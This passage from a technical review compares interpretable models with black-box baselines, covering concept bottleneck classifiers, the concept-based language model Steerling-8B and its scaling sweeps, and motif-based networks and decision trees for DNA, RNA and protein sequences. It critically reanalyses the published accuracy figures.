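|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (CEBaB) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 64.4% |
| Beer | 88.2% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Hotels | 98.1% | 97.9% | 98.1% |

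The concept bottlenecks lose 1.3 and 3.8 points on restaurants and almost nothing on beer and hotels. The 1.3-point loss is doubtful, since the standard bottleneck's F1 on restaurants was half a point higher than RoBERTa's. These three datasets suit the method because people had already decided which aspects of a beer or a hotel matter and marked them in the reviews.

Such lists are harder to write for hate speech, where much depends on tone and intent. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses adjectives as concepts. Social scientists compiled the list, a language model estimates how well each adjective fits a post, and a small classifier learns which adjectives matter for each label. The method averaged a macro F1 of 0.69 across five datasets and beat the most recent published result on four.

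Those published results come from other models with other encoders, so the lead does not show that the bottleneck did not lower performance. In a more informative experiment, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues gave the classifier a transformer's vector as well as the adjectives, and performance rose by 1.8% on average. They take this as a sign that the adjectives add something to the vector, but it also means the vector contains useful information that the adjectives miss.

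### Concept scores that contain the label

CB-LLM, the model of Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, avoids the millions of calls. The researchers build it in five steps.

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, between 208 and 476 per dataset.
2. A sentence-embedding model turns each concept and each training text into a vector. The product of the two vectors is the text's score on that concept.
3. A correction step uses the text's true label. It keeps a positive score if the concept comes from the list for that label and sets all other scores to zero.
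4. RoBERTa-base and a concept layer learn to reproduce these scores.
5. A linear layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, learns to compute the label from the concept layer.

The baseline is fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, so the comparison is matched. The last column of the table shows results for the researchers' own combination of TBM and C3M, in which Llama 3 8B scored the concepts for 1,000 texts per dataset.

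| Dataset | RoBERTa-base | CB-LLM without correction | CB-LLM with correction | TBM and C3M, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 92.7% |
| Yelp, two labels | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| AG News | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% | 89.7% |
| DBPedia | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 98.4% |

Without the correction, CB-LLM is 0.9 to 5.0 points less accurate than RoBERTa, making about twice as many errors on three datasets and three times as many on Yelp. The correction brings it within 0.6 points of RoBERTa and slightly ahead on two datasets. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that interpretable models can avoid the accuracy trade-off.

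The correction writes the label into the concept scores. For example, if "unfriendly staff" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about unfriendly staff gets a training score of zero for that concept. To reproduce such scores, the network has to predict the label first and then suppress every concept from the other list. The linear layer only needs to detect which list is active. Since the concept layer has already learned to classify the reviews, it is unsurprising that this model matches an ordinary classifier.

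Part of the gain may be legitimate. Embedding similarity is a crude way to score concepts, and "wonderful staff" and "unfriendly staff" may get similar scores because both are about staff. The correction removes many such mistakes. To separate this effect from leakage, one could check the concept scores on reviews where a concept and the label disagree, such as positive reviews with a complaint about the staff. The human study instead showed people the texts on which a concept scored highest. An "unfriendly staff" score that leaked the label would pass that test, since the texts with the highest scores would still be complaints about staff.

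The uncorrected gap is therefore a better guide to how much accuracy is lost through the bottleneck, although it also includes errors from the crude scoring. The combined version of TBM and C3M lost a similar amount, 0.7 to 5.4 points, with far fewer scored texts. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues write that uncorrected CB-LLM significantly outperforms this version, but in their table CB-LLM scores lower on three of the four datasets.

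### Concepts that the network finds for itself

ECO-Concept, by Sun, Wang and colleagues, learns 20 concept vectors without a predefined list of concepts. It divides each word's attention among the vectors, with most going to one or a few of them. A concept's score is the total attention its vector receives, and a linear layer computes the label from the 20 scores. The method then prompts GPT-4o to describe what the words of each concept have in common, and GPT-4o-mini uses the description to mark matching words in other texts. Further training adjusts the concepts to match those marks more closely.

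ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as RoBERTa with an ordinary output layer on all seven datasets tested. It led by 1.5 points on restaurant reviews and by at most 0.3 points on the others, and both models scored 93.7% on IMDB. The researchers also report that the training stage meant to make concepts clearer left accuracy largely unchanged or slightly lower.

But by the researchers' own measure, only 65% of the 20 concepts had a clear meaning on IMDB, and the share ranged from 60% to 85% across datasets. Seven of the 20 numbers that determine the label on IMDB therefore have no clear meaning, so the matched gap of zero applies to a model that a reader can only partly interpret. Retraining the linear layer on the 13 meaningful concepts would give a more relevant figure.

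The latest model of this kind, from *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026), attaches a small network to each of several transformer layers, whereas most concept models use only the last layer. Each network turns its layer's vectors into concept scores. Learned gates filter the scores, and the final classifier receives only summaries of the filtered scores. After training, a language model names the concepts based on the phrases that activate them.

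Ranjbar and colleagues compared their method with unrestricted versions of the encoders. Its performance was close to ModernBERT's at detecting toxic comments. On GoEmotions, a dataset with fine-grained emotion labels, its macro F1 was lower than RoBERTa's, especially for rare labels. A variant that reads from a frozen encoder already trained on the task closed much of this gap, which may be because such an encoder has already separated the labels, so less of the separation depends on the concepts. Ranjbar and colleagues describe their method as a trade-off between accuracy and the ability to audit a model.

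They also tested whether the classifier relies on its concepts by removing those that most supported a prediction and, for comparison, the same number of random ones. Removing the supporting concepts had a larger effect, so the classifier uses them. The test doesn't show whether the concepts' names are right.

### Whether concepts help the people who see them

A loss of accuracy might be acceptable if users make better decisions with concepts than with a label alone. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 705 people. In one study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they assigned photographs of sparrows to one of two species. Each participant saw ten items, and the model was right on eight.

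| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Participants who saw concepts were 2 to 4 points more accurate than those who saw only the label, but none of these differences was significant. Concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong, where participants who saw concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

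About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, and the improvement over showing the label only just reaches statistical significance. The remaining participants may simply have been more motivated, although the same exclusion made no difference for emails. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help mainly when users find the task hard, can easily verify the concepts and actively use them.

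Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much a less accurate model would reduce its users' accuracy. People who could change the sparrow concepts were right 89% of the time when the model was right and 60% when it was wrong. If they kept behaving the same way, each percentage point of lost model accuracy would lower their own accuracy by only about 0.3 points. If the four-point advantage over a bare label is real, a concept model could then be more than ten points less accurate than a black box without making its users less accurate. But that advantage might be due to chance, and people may treat a less accurate model differently.

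Sun, Wang and colleagues tested whether concepts help people understand the model by asking participants to guess its output. On beer reviews, participants were right 81% of the time without an explanation and 98% with one from ECO-Concept. On AG News, they were right 71% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one. This measures how well people can predict the model's output, including its mistakes, but not whether they make better decisions.

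### A concept module inside a language model

A review classifier may need only a few dozen concepts, but a language model has to predict text on any subject. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a concept layer for language models that they built at the company Guide Labs. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights. It is a diffusion language model, so it generates text by filling in masked tokens, which it does in blocks of 64.

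Between the transformer and the output layer, a concept module splits the transformer's vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- The known part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts. The researchers extracted these concepts from millions of documents and trained a separate network to mark them in the training text.
- The unknown part, u, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 concepts without names. The model learns them to represent what the known concepts leave out.
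- The residual, ε, is whatever remains after subtracting k and u from h.

In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at a time. The output layer is linear, so each candidate token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept to steer what the model writes.

However, the decomposition is exact for any k and u because the residual, the unnamed channel in the restaurant example, makes up the difference. When the model generates text, the output layer therefore receives the same h as it would without the module. The module itself removes no information, so any loss of capability has to come from training. Training rewards the model for recognizing the known concepts and sometimes drops the residual so that the model learns to rely on it less.

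Madsen and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion weights without the residual. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. They called the penalty large and kept the residual. The model without the residual could still use the 101,196 unnamed concepts, so a model limited to named concepts would probably lose more accuracy.

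Another of their experiments shows that capability scores are a poor measure of leakage. During training, they often replace the model's predicted concepts with the annotated ones, partly to prevent the predictions from picking up other information. When they phased this out completely, capability did not change, but the words each concept promoted matched its name less well, with an average rating of about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

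### What the training sweeps measured

To find out whether the module makes models worse as they grow, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it on the same text. They did this for diffusion models and for autoregressive models, the usual kind that predicts the next token. For each of four compute budgets, they trained several sizes of model and estimated the lowest loss L* that the budget allows. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They then fitted a power law in the amount of compute C:

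L*(C) = a·C^α

A more negative exponent α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The irreducible loss, estimated with a second formula, is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The table gives its 90% interval in brackets.

| Models | Exponent | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
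| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

With ten times the compute, the loss of the autoregressive models falls by 13% without the module and 15% with it, and that of the diffusion models falls by 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed amount to the loss, rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

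This is encouraging, because a growing penalty should have produced the opposite pattern. But the reported offset is a difference between exponents, not between losses, so the two loss curves do not stay a fixed distance apart. Taken literally, the exponents imply that the models with concepts start out worse and catch up. The size of the penalty at a given budget also depends on the constant a, so the exponents alone don't determine it.

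Much of the catching up could be an artifact of the concept library, which is the same size in every model. The smallest transformer has 9.2 million weights, and the concept module raises the total to 82.8 million. At 1.5 billion weights, the module adds only 14%, and it makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B. The library therefore uses much of a small model's compute but little of a large one's. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the slopes too steep.

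It also means the penalty has two parts. The library's overhead shrinks with scale, but the penalty from training a model to use human concepts might shrink, stay constant or grow. The total could fall even if the second part grew. Comparison with a plain model that has an equally large module but no concepts to learn would help separate the two.

The matched comparison also covers a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" of compute in the paper's abstract. The plain models used from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and those with concepts used from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰, so the ranges overlap over roughly one order of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, 760 times the most used by any plain model, and has no plain counterpart.

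The irreducible losses can't fill this gap. They should depend mostly on how predictable the text is, and both models in each pair learned from the same text. Yet the estimates are about 0.7 lower for the interpretable models, with wide, overlapping intervals. The data are probably too sparse to determine the irreducible loss, so this difference doesn't show that interpretable models do better in the long run.

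Madsen and colleagues also used their small models with concepts to predict that Steerling-8B would have a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, but it shows only that the loss of interpretable models is predictable. To measure how much the concept module changes the loss at this size, someone would have to train the same 8B model without it.

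### Steerling-8B against its peers

Madsen and colleagues instead compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. They trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens, and the other models each took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 54.6% |
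| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 67.3% |

The six other models average 57.8%. Steerling-8B scores 6 points lower, or about 11% in relative terms, which fits the paper's summary that it is within roughly 10% of its peers. It scores 16 points below the best of them.

These models differ in training data, compute and design, and the data matter a great deal. Steerling-8B scored 14% on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, after its main training run and 44% after a further run with more math and code. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B falls behind the two models that it beats overall (last column). Its lead over them therefore reflects the extra math training, and its deficit to the others may equally reflect less compute or weaker data. Neither difference is strong evidence about the effect of the concept module.

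Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale, but they chose the four measures themselves, and training directly optimizes the properties behind three of them. One measure is the share of each prediction that comes from concepts, named and unnamed, which is 88% for Steerling-8B. Another is the error in recognizing known concepts, which is only 0.002, but almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage typically contained ten, a model that always guessed each concept's average frequency would have an error below 0.003.

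The fourth measure is how well the words a concept promotes match its name. Training does not target this match directly. A language model rated Steerling-8B's concepts at 3.8 out of 5. None of the four measures tests whether people can use the concepts to predict or correct what the model does.

The sweeps measured language-modeling loss, and a small difference in that loss doesn't translate into a known difference in classification accuracy. Fine-tuning the models from the sweeps on SST-2 or SNLI, with and without the module, would measure the difference in accuracy directly.

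### Other language models with a matched baseline

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, measured accuracy on benchmark tasks. Their model, PRISM, is a prototype classifier whose labels are all the possible next tokens. It compares the transformer's final vector with a set of learned prototypes, keeps the most similar ones and sums them, weighted by similarity. The output layer maps each prototype to a fixed list of tokens that the prototype makes more or less likely. Training also pulls the prototypes towards the vectors of real text, so users can look up the passages behind a prediction.

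Ley and colleagues trained PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion weights on up to 50 billion tokens, along with matched models without prototypes. Averaged over the benchmarks, PRISM was either more accurate than the matched models or less accurate by a small margin, at most 2.5 percentage points.

But PRISM also has a residual, which adds back the part of the vector that the prototypes don't reproduce, so the output layer receives the full vector, as in Steerling. Ley and colleagues explain that this keeps prediction quality from depending entirely on the prototypes. The gap of up to 2.5 points measures how much performance drops when a model is trained to organize its vectors around prototypes. Predicting from the prototypes alone would be a stricter test.

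Ranjbar and colleagues tried a smaller task of this type, in which the language model Qwen had to fill in a missing verb. The version without concepts still ranked the possible verbs better. A few concepts can be enough to tell a toxic comment from a harmless one, but a short list of concepts is unlikely to cover the distinctions needed to choose among thousands of words.

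## Interpretable networks and rules for DNA, RNA and protein sequences

Many questions about DNA require far fewer distinctions than predicting text does. Whether a regulatory protein binds to a stretch of DNA often depends on one or two motifs of roughly 6 to 15 letters. Public databases list hundreds of motifs and the proteins that bind them, so a network's explanations can use terms that biologists know.

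A single convolutional filter can represent a whole motif. Biologists describe a motif by how often each letter occurs at each position. To score a stretch of DNA, they divide each letter's frequency in the motif by its frequency in ordinary DNA, take the logarithm, and sum the results. *Multinomial Convolutions for Joint Modeling of Regulatory Motifs and Sequence Activity Readouts* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the ordinary frequencies in human DNA as 29.5% each for A and T and 20.5% each for C and G. If 90% of a protein's binding sites have a T at some position, a T there adds ln(0.90/0.295), or 1.12, to the score. If only 5% have a G there, a G adds ln(0.05/0.205), or −1.41. A filter computes the same kind of sum, so its weights can be read as a motif.

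In an ordinary CNN, individual filters often cannot be read as motifs, because later layers combine the filters and training can spread one motif over several of them. Interpretable networks for DNA therefore restrict either the filters or how later layers combine them.

### How these studies measure performance

Accuracy is less common here than in text classification, partly because the positive class is often rare. Most studies report one of these measures instead:

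- AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.
- AUPRC is the average precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Guessing gives the share of positives in the data, so values from different datasets aren't comparable.
- For measured quantities, such as how strongly a piece of DNA activates a gene, studies report the correlation between predictions and measurements, or R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

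AUROC can be high even when most of a classifier's positive predictions are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 windows contain a real site, and a classifier gives high scores to 90 of these and to 1% of the others. The 99 false positives barely lower AUROC, but only 48% of the high-scoring windows contain a real site.

### One small network per motif

*ExplaiNN* (Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues, 2023) describes an additive model for DNA made of many small networks, called units, each with a single filter. A unit scans the sequence with its filter, keeps the strongest match in each region, and passes these matches through two small layers to produce one number. The model's output is a weighted sum of these numbers. Since no layer combines filters, each filter has to learn a useful motif by itself.

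The main test of ExplaiNN was to predict which of 50 regulatory proteins bind to 200-letter stretches of accessible DNA. Its AUPRC rose with the number of units and levelled off at about 100. At that size, ExplaiNN did better on average than three CNNs, two with one convolutional layer and one with three. It came close to DanQ, a black box that adds a recurrent network to its convolutional filters.

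ExplaiNN also found about as many known motifs as post-hoc methods found in DanQ. The 50 proteins bind 33 kinds of motif. ExplaiNN with 100 units recovered 19 of them, and each post-hoc method recovered 19 or 20 from DanQ.

A unit's weight can be misleading on its own, so a reader has to look at the unit's output multiplied by its weight. Several units with filters that matched the motif of the protein CTCF had negative weights for CTCF binding, which would suggest that the motif counted against binding, but these units contributed almost nothing to the predictions.

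The additive form did lower performance on another task, predicting how strongly stretches of fly DNA called enhancers increase the activity of genes. Novakovsky and colleagues trained ExplaiNN on the same data as DeepSTARR, a CNN that makes these predictions. ExplaiNN's correlation with the measurements was 0.61 for enhancers of developmental genes, compared with 0.68 for DeepSTARR, and 0.71 for enhancers of housekeeping genes, compared with 0.74. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 46% to 37% for developmental enhancers and from 55% to 50% for housekeeping enhancers.

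### What a sum of motifs can't express

To find out what ExplaiNN was missing, Novakovsky and colleagues placed one motif at the centre of random sequences and inserted a different motif at varying distances from it. They subtracted the effect of each motif on its own, so any remaining effect came from the combination. DeepSTARR predicted extra activity when the two motifs were close together. ExplaiNN's predictions changed no more than they did for a meaningless five-letter control sequence.

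When the researchers slid a second copy of the same motif instead, ExplaiNN did learn the effect of distance, and its results agreed with DeepSTARR's for two of the three motifs. One unit detects both copies, and the small layers inside it can combine them. A version without those layers learned no distance effects. The interactions that ExplaiNN loses are therefore those between different motifs.

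A bag of words can't handle negation for the same reason. Suppose an enhancer is active only if motifs A and B are both in its left half or both in its right half. Across the two active arrangements, each motif appears once on the left and once on the right, and the same is true of the two inactive ones. In a sum, the two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the active arrangements can't both score above the threshold while the inactive ones both score below it. A sum can still detect whether both motifs are present, for example with a weight of 1 for each and a threshold of 1.5. But it can't detect whether they are near each other, unless they are so close that one filter covers both.

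### Attention over motifs

*A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) describes ARGMINN, a model designed to recover these interactions in three steps.

1. A layer of filters scans the sequence for motifs. During training, a penalty applies whenever two filters respond to the same letters, so each motif tends to end up in one filter.
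2. Attention layers select some of the matches, based on their strength and position, and use them to update a memory vector.
3. A linear layer computes the prediction from the memory vector.

High attention at a position points to a particular motif match, so a reader can see which matches the model used and how far apart they are. It is harder to see how the model combines them, because small opaque networks update the memory vector.

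Tseng and colleagues proved that ARGMINN can recognize any arrangement of motifs that first-order logic can describe, and that ExplaiNN can't. They tested this on artificial sequences based on the protein REST, whose motif has two halves that must occur in the right order and orientation. ARGMINN classified 90.9% of the sequences correctly and ExplaiNN 73.4%.

The next table compares both models with a standard CNN that has the same number of filters. The first six datasets are random sequences with planted motifs, and the last five come from experiments on human cells.

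| Dataset | Accuracy: ARGMINN | CNN | ExplaiNN | AUROC: ARGMINN | CNN | ExplaiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 89.8% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 0.955 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| TAL/GATA | 88.4% | 83.8% | 85.6% | 0.954 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| E2F6 | 90.8% | 89.5% | 87.1% | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| JUND/TEAD | 98.8% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| REST | 88.3% | 77.1% | 85.6% | 0.947 | 0.835 | 0.929 |
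| SPI1/CTCF | 90.9% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 0.968 | 0.931 | 0.955 |
| CTCF binding | 76.9% | 77.5% | 78.2% | 0.848 | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| FOXA binding | 72.8% | 73.4% | 73.0% | 0.805 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Accessible DNA, HepG2 cells | 73.0% | 73.0% | 74.1% | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| Accessible DNA, HL-60 cells | 75.3% | 76.0% | 76.9% | 0.833 | 0.842 | 0.853 |
| Accessible DNA, K562 cells | 76.2% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 0.848 | 0.852 | 0.860 |

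ExplaiNN trails ARGMINN by only 2.7 points on the REST data in the table, compared with 17.5 points in the separate REST test. The gap is probably smaller because the negative sequences in the table's version never contain both halves of the motif. A model can therefore classify the sequences by checking that both halves are present, which a sum can do.

ARGMINN no longer leads on the experimental data, where ExplaiNN has the highest AUROC on all five datasets. ARGMINN scores below the CNN on four of them, by at most 0.009. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to signals other than motifs, such as the share of G and C in a sequence, which help prediction without explaining how genes are regulated. These signals resemble the hypothesis shortcuts in natural language inference. But ExplaiNN is also built around motifs and does better than the CNN, so an interpretable design need not lower performance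 on these datasets.

The comparison provides little evidence about strong black boxes because the networks had only 8 to 20 filters, while ExplaiNN needed about 100 units in its own study. Tseng and colleagues also trained each model three times and kept the run with the best test accuracy, which makes every score somewhat too high.

On the artificial data, at least 91% of the motif matches that ARGMINN uses overlapped a planted motif. On four experimental datasets, only 19% to 33% overlapped sites where an independent study had detected a bound protein. That study may have missed some sites, but a match isn't necessarily a place where a protein binds.

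### Starting from known motifs

*An intrinsically interpretable neural network architecture for sequence-to-function learning* (Balcı, Ebeid and colleagues, 2023) presents tiSFM, a model that predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is in different types of immune cell. It uses 862 known mouse motifs as its filters instead of learning the motifs from scratch.

1. It scans the sequence with each motif and converts the match scores to values between 0 and 1.
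2. For each motif, it combines the matches into one number. A learned setting determines whether this is closer to the average match or to the strongest one.
3. It multiplies each motif's number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the numbers for all the motifs. One motif can therefore weaken or strengthen the effect of another.
4. It computes a weighted sum for each type of cell.

The baseline was AI-TAC, a CNN that its developers had tuned extensively for this dataset. tiSFM explained more of the variation than AI-TAC for every cell lineage, with about a third as many parameters. Of tiSFM's optional parts, the interactions in step 3 improved performance the most. Performance rose further when Balcı and colleagues let training adjust the motifs, and 92% of the adjusted filters still resembled their original motif more than any other.

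A plain linear model using the strongest match for each motif did worse than AI-TAC, so known motifs alone aren't enough. AI-TAC may have been at a disadvantage, because Balcı and colleagues retrained it to predict eight groups of cells with a different loss function, but its settings had been tuned for the original task.

The final sum is readable, but step 3 uses a table of 862 × 862 (about 743,000) learned weights. Step 2 also discards most position information, so tiSFM can represent which motifs occur together but probably not how far apart they are.

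Park and colleagues reported a larger gain with a simpler restriction. Their model, MuSeAM, learns its own filters, but each must be a motif whose letter frequencies add up to 1 at every position. The output is a weighted sum of the filters' strongest matches. On 2,440 DNA sequences tested in human liver cells, the rank correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.52, compared with 0.42 for the best ordinary CNN.

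Park and colleagues searched many settings for both MuSeAM and the CNN. The CNN's range included MuSeAM's number of layers, number of filters and filter length, so restricting the network to motifs may itself have helped. This is plausible with so few sequences, because a network that can only learn motifs is less able to fit noise. They caution that their design may not always beat an ordinary CNN.

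### Drug resistance in HIV proteins

Proteins have received less attention. ProSeNet's prototypes lowered accuracy by 0.4 points in classifying protein families. *Convolutional Motif Kernel Networks* (Ditz, Reuter and Pfeifer, 2021) provides another comparison, using a network that stores pairs of a motif and a position. The network measures how well the input matches each motif near its position, then computes the label through linear layers.

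The network uses the amino acids of a viral protein to predict whether HIV is resistant to a drug. The CNN in the table is the same network with an ordinary convolutional layer in place of the motif layer, so the comparison is nearly matched. The random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Drug class | Motif kernel network | CNN | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protease inhibitors | 92% | 91% | 92% |
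| NRTIs | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| NNRTIs | 91% | 89% | 88% |

The interpretable network scored 1 to 2 points higher than the CNN, but accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points (one standard deviation) across drugs and data splits, so the results show no loss but don't establish a gain. The task may also be too easy to reveal a difference between the models. Resistance depends largely on mutations at known positions, and Ditz and colleagues used prior biological knowledge to fix the "motif" length at a single amino acid. A model that checks individual positions can do well on this task.

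Of the ten positions most important to the network for each drug class, seven to nine were already known sites of resistance mutations. The explanations also contained an error that an expert could catch. For the drug nelfinavir, the network treated asparagine at position 88 as a sign of resistance, although that is the normal amino acid there.

Ditz and colleagues also tested the network on splice sites, where cells cut RNA to remove parts of it. On one benchmark, its AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 was no better than that of earlier methods, but its AUPRC was 0.65, compared with 0.29 to 0.42 for the others. AUPRC could rise this much without a higher AUROC if the network improved only the top of the ranking. The difference could also come from the test data, since the earlier scores were taken from other publications.

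### Decision trees with features from a language model

A decision tree labels a sequence through a series of tests, such as whether position 50 is a G. Trees are easy to follow but bad at finding motifs. In *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*, Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary trees to detect whether "TATA" occurs anywhere in a sequence. Each test checked only one position, so the trees memorized training sequences and did poorly on new ones.

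DEFT uses the language model GPT-4o to propose better questions for a decision tree. At each branch, GPT-4o describes several features and writes a short program to compute each one, such as the share of G in a certain window of the sequence. DEFT measures how well each feature separates the classes, and GPT-4o uses the scores to revise its proposals over 20 rounds. The finished tree runs without the language model.

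The table shows accuracy on three tasks. The pausing task is to predict where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA temporarily stops. Promoters are the regions where copying starts.

| Model | Pausing | Promoters | Enhancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 86.8% | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Transformer | 87.6% | 83.5% | 70.4% |
| Ordinary tree | 75.0% | 79.3% | 67.4% |
| DEFT | 86.9% | 83.3% | 76.7% |

DEFT was 0.2 to 2.3 points less accurate than the better black-box network on each task. On enhancers, scores varied by 4.5 to 6.5 points between runs for DEFT and both networks, so the accuracy gap there may be due to chance. On pausing, DEFT's AUPRC was 0.912 and the transformer's was 0.942, a clearer difference than in accuracy. A tree with at most six levels of questions has at most 64 end points, and all sequences that reach the same end point get the same score. The tree can therefore rank sequences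 only coarsely, even if it classifies them well.

Huynh and colleagues also measured the effect of instructing GPT-4o to propose features that are simple, intuitive and relevant to biology. Removing this instruction raised accuracy on pausing from 76.2% to 81.0% for trees with one level, from 82.3% to 85.5% with two, and from 85.6% to 86.7% with three. Requiring readable features thus lowered accuracy less in deeper trees, which can combine more features.

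### Ten features against a CNN

DEFT is now one component of a larger system, *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026). SeqMaestro tries several kinds of readable model, including trees, linear models and sums of curves, and combines them with features that record single positions, count short patterns, or run small programs written by GPT-5.4. It then removes features until at most ten remain and chooses the small model that performs best on validation data.

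The tests cover four biological questions:

- Polycomb: whether a segment of mouse DNA regains a chemical mark early or late after losing it (5,789 segments).
- Pausing: whether the copying enzyme pauses at a site (about 500,000 sites).
- eIF4E: whether cells need the protein eIF4E to translate an RNA molecule efficiently (2,390 molecules). Separate models use the part before the coding region (5′ UTR), the coding region, or the part after it (3′ UTR).
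- PTBP1: whether the protein PTBP1 makes cells skip or include an exon, a section of RNA (883 exons). A related task is to predict how much its inclusion changes.

The table shows AUROC, except in the last row, which is R². The motif and position columns show linear models on features from post-hoc explanations of the CNN, the motif-discovery program STREME, and databases of known motifs. Each of these models uses at most ten features, except the one in the last column. The boosted trees are a black box that uses all of SeqMaestro's candidate features.

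| Task | SeqMaestro | CNN | Boosted trees | CNN's motifs | CNN's positions | STREME motifs | Known motifs | All known motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polycomb | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.610 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Pausing | 0.960 | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.801 | 0.936 | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.882 |
| eIF4E, 5′ UTR | 0.615 | 0.622 | 0.640 | none found | 0.570 | 0.593 | 0.613 | 0.587 |
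| eIF4E, coding region | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.813 | 0.684 | 0.819 | 0.834 | 0.841 |
| eIF4E, 3′ UTR | 0.729 | 0.759 | 0.726 | 0.698 | 0.631 | 0.740 | 0.733 | 0.726 |
| PTBP1, direction | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.722 | 0.533 | 0.704 | 0.725 | 0.720 |
| PTBP1, amount (R²) | 0.115 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.032 |

Saveliev and colleagues report that SeqMaestro matched or exceeded the CNN on five of the seven datasets. Four of these results are statistical ties. SeqMaestro clearly outperformed the CNN only on the amount of change in exon inclusion, where it still explained just 11.5% of the variation. It did worse than the CNN on pausing and the 3′ UTR.

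The loss on pausing is larger than it looks. One minus the AUROC is the share of pairs of a positive and a negative example that a model ranks in the wrong order. This share is 4.0% for SeqMaestro, two and a half times the CNN's 1.6%.

Pausing is also by far the largest dataset. The CNN for the PTBP1 direction task had 613,249 parameters but only 618 training exons, so it could gain little from its flexibility. If Saveliev and colleagues split these exons in the same proportions as the Polycomb data, the test set had about 177 exons, and the standard error of an AUROC near 0.87 is almost 0.03. SeqMaestro's lead of 0.013 is well within that. Similarly, SoPa, the soft-pattern text classifier, was furthest ahead of black boxes when training data was scarce.

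The boosted trees use the same candidate features as SeqMaestro, without the limit of ten or the need to be readable. On pausing they score 0.981, nearly as high as the CNN. The features therefore contain enough information, and most of SeqMaestro's loss on pausing comes from compressing them into a small readable model.

### Where the readable features come from

The PTBP1 results show why the choice of features matters. PTBP1 binds to stretches rich in C and U. Cells usually skip an exon when PTBP1 binds before it, and often include the exon when PTBP1 binds after it. Motif counts that cover both sides of the exon can't distinguish these cases, and models based on them scored between 0.70 and 0.73.

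SeqMaestro's features measure each side of the exon separately. The first split in one of its trees tests whether the pair "CU" occurs at least five more times before the exon than after it. PTBP1 causes skipping in 79% of the exons that meet this condition, compared with 48% of all the training exons. Without features that the language model wrote, the best ten-feature model scored only 0.656.

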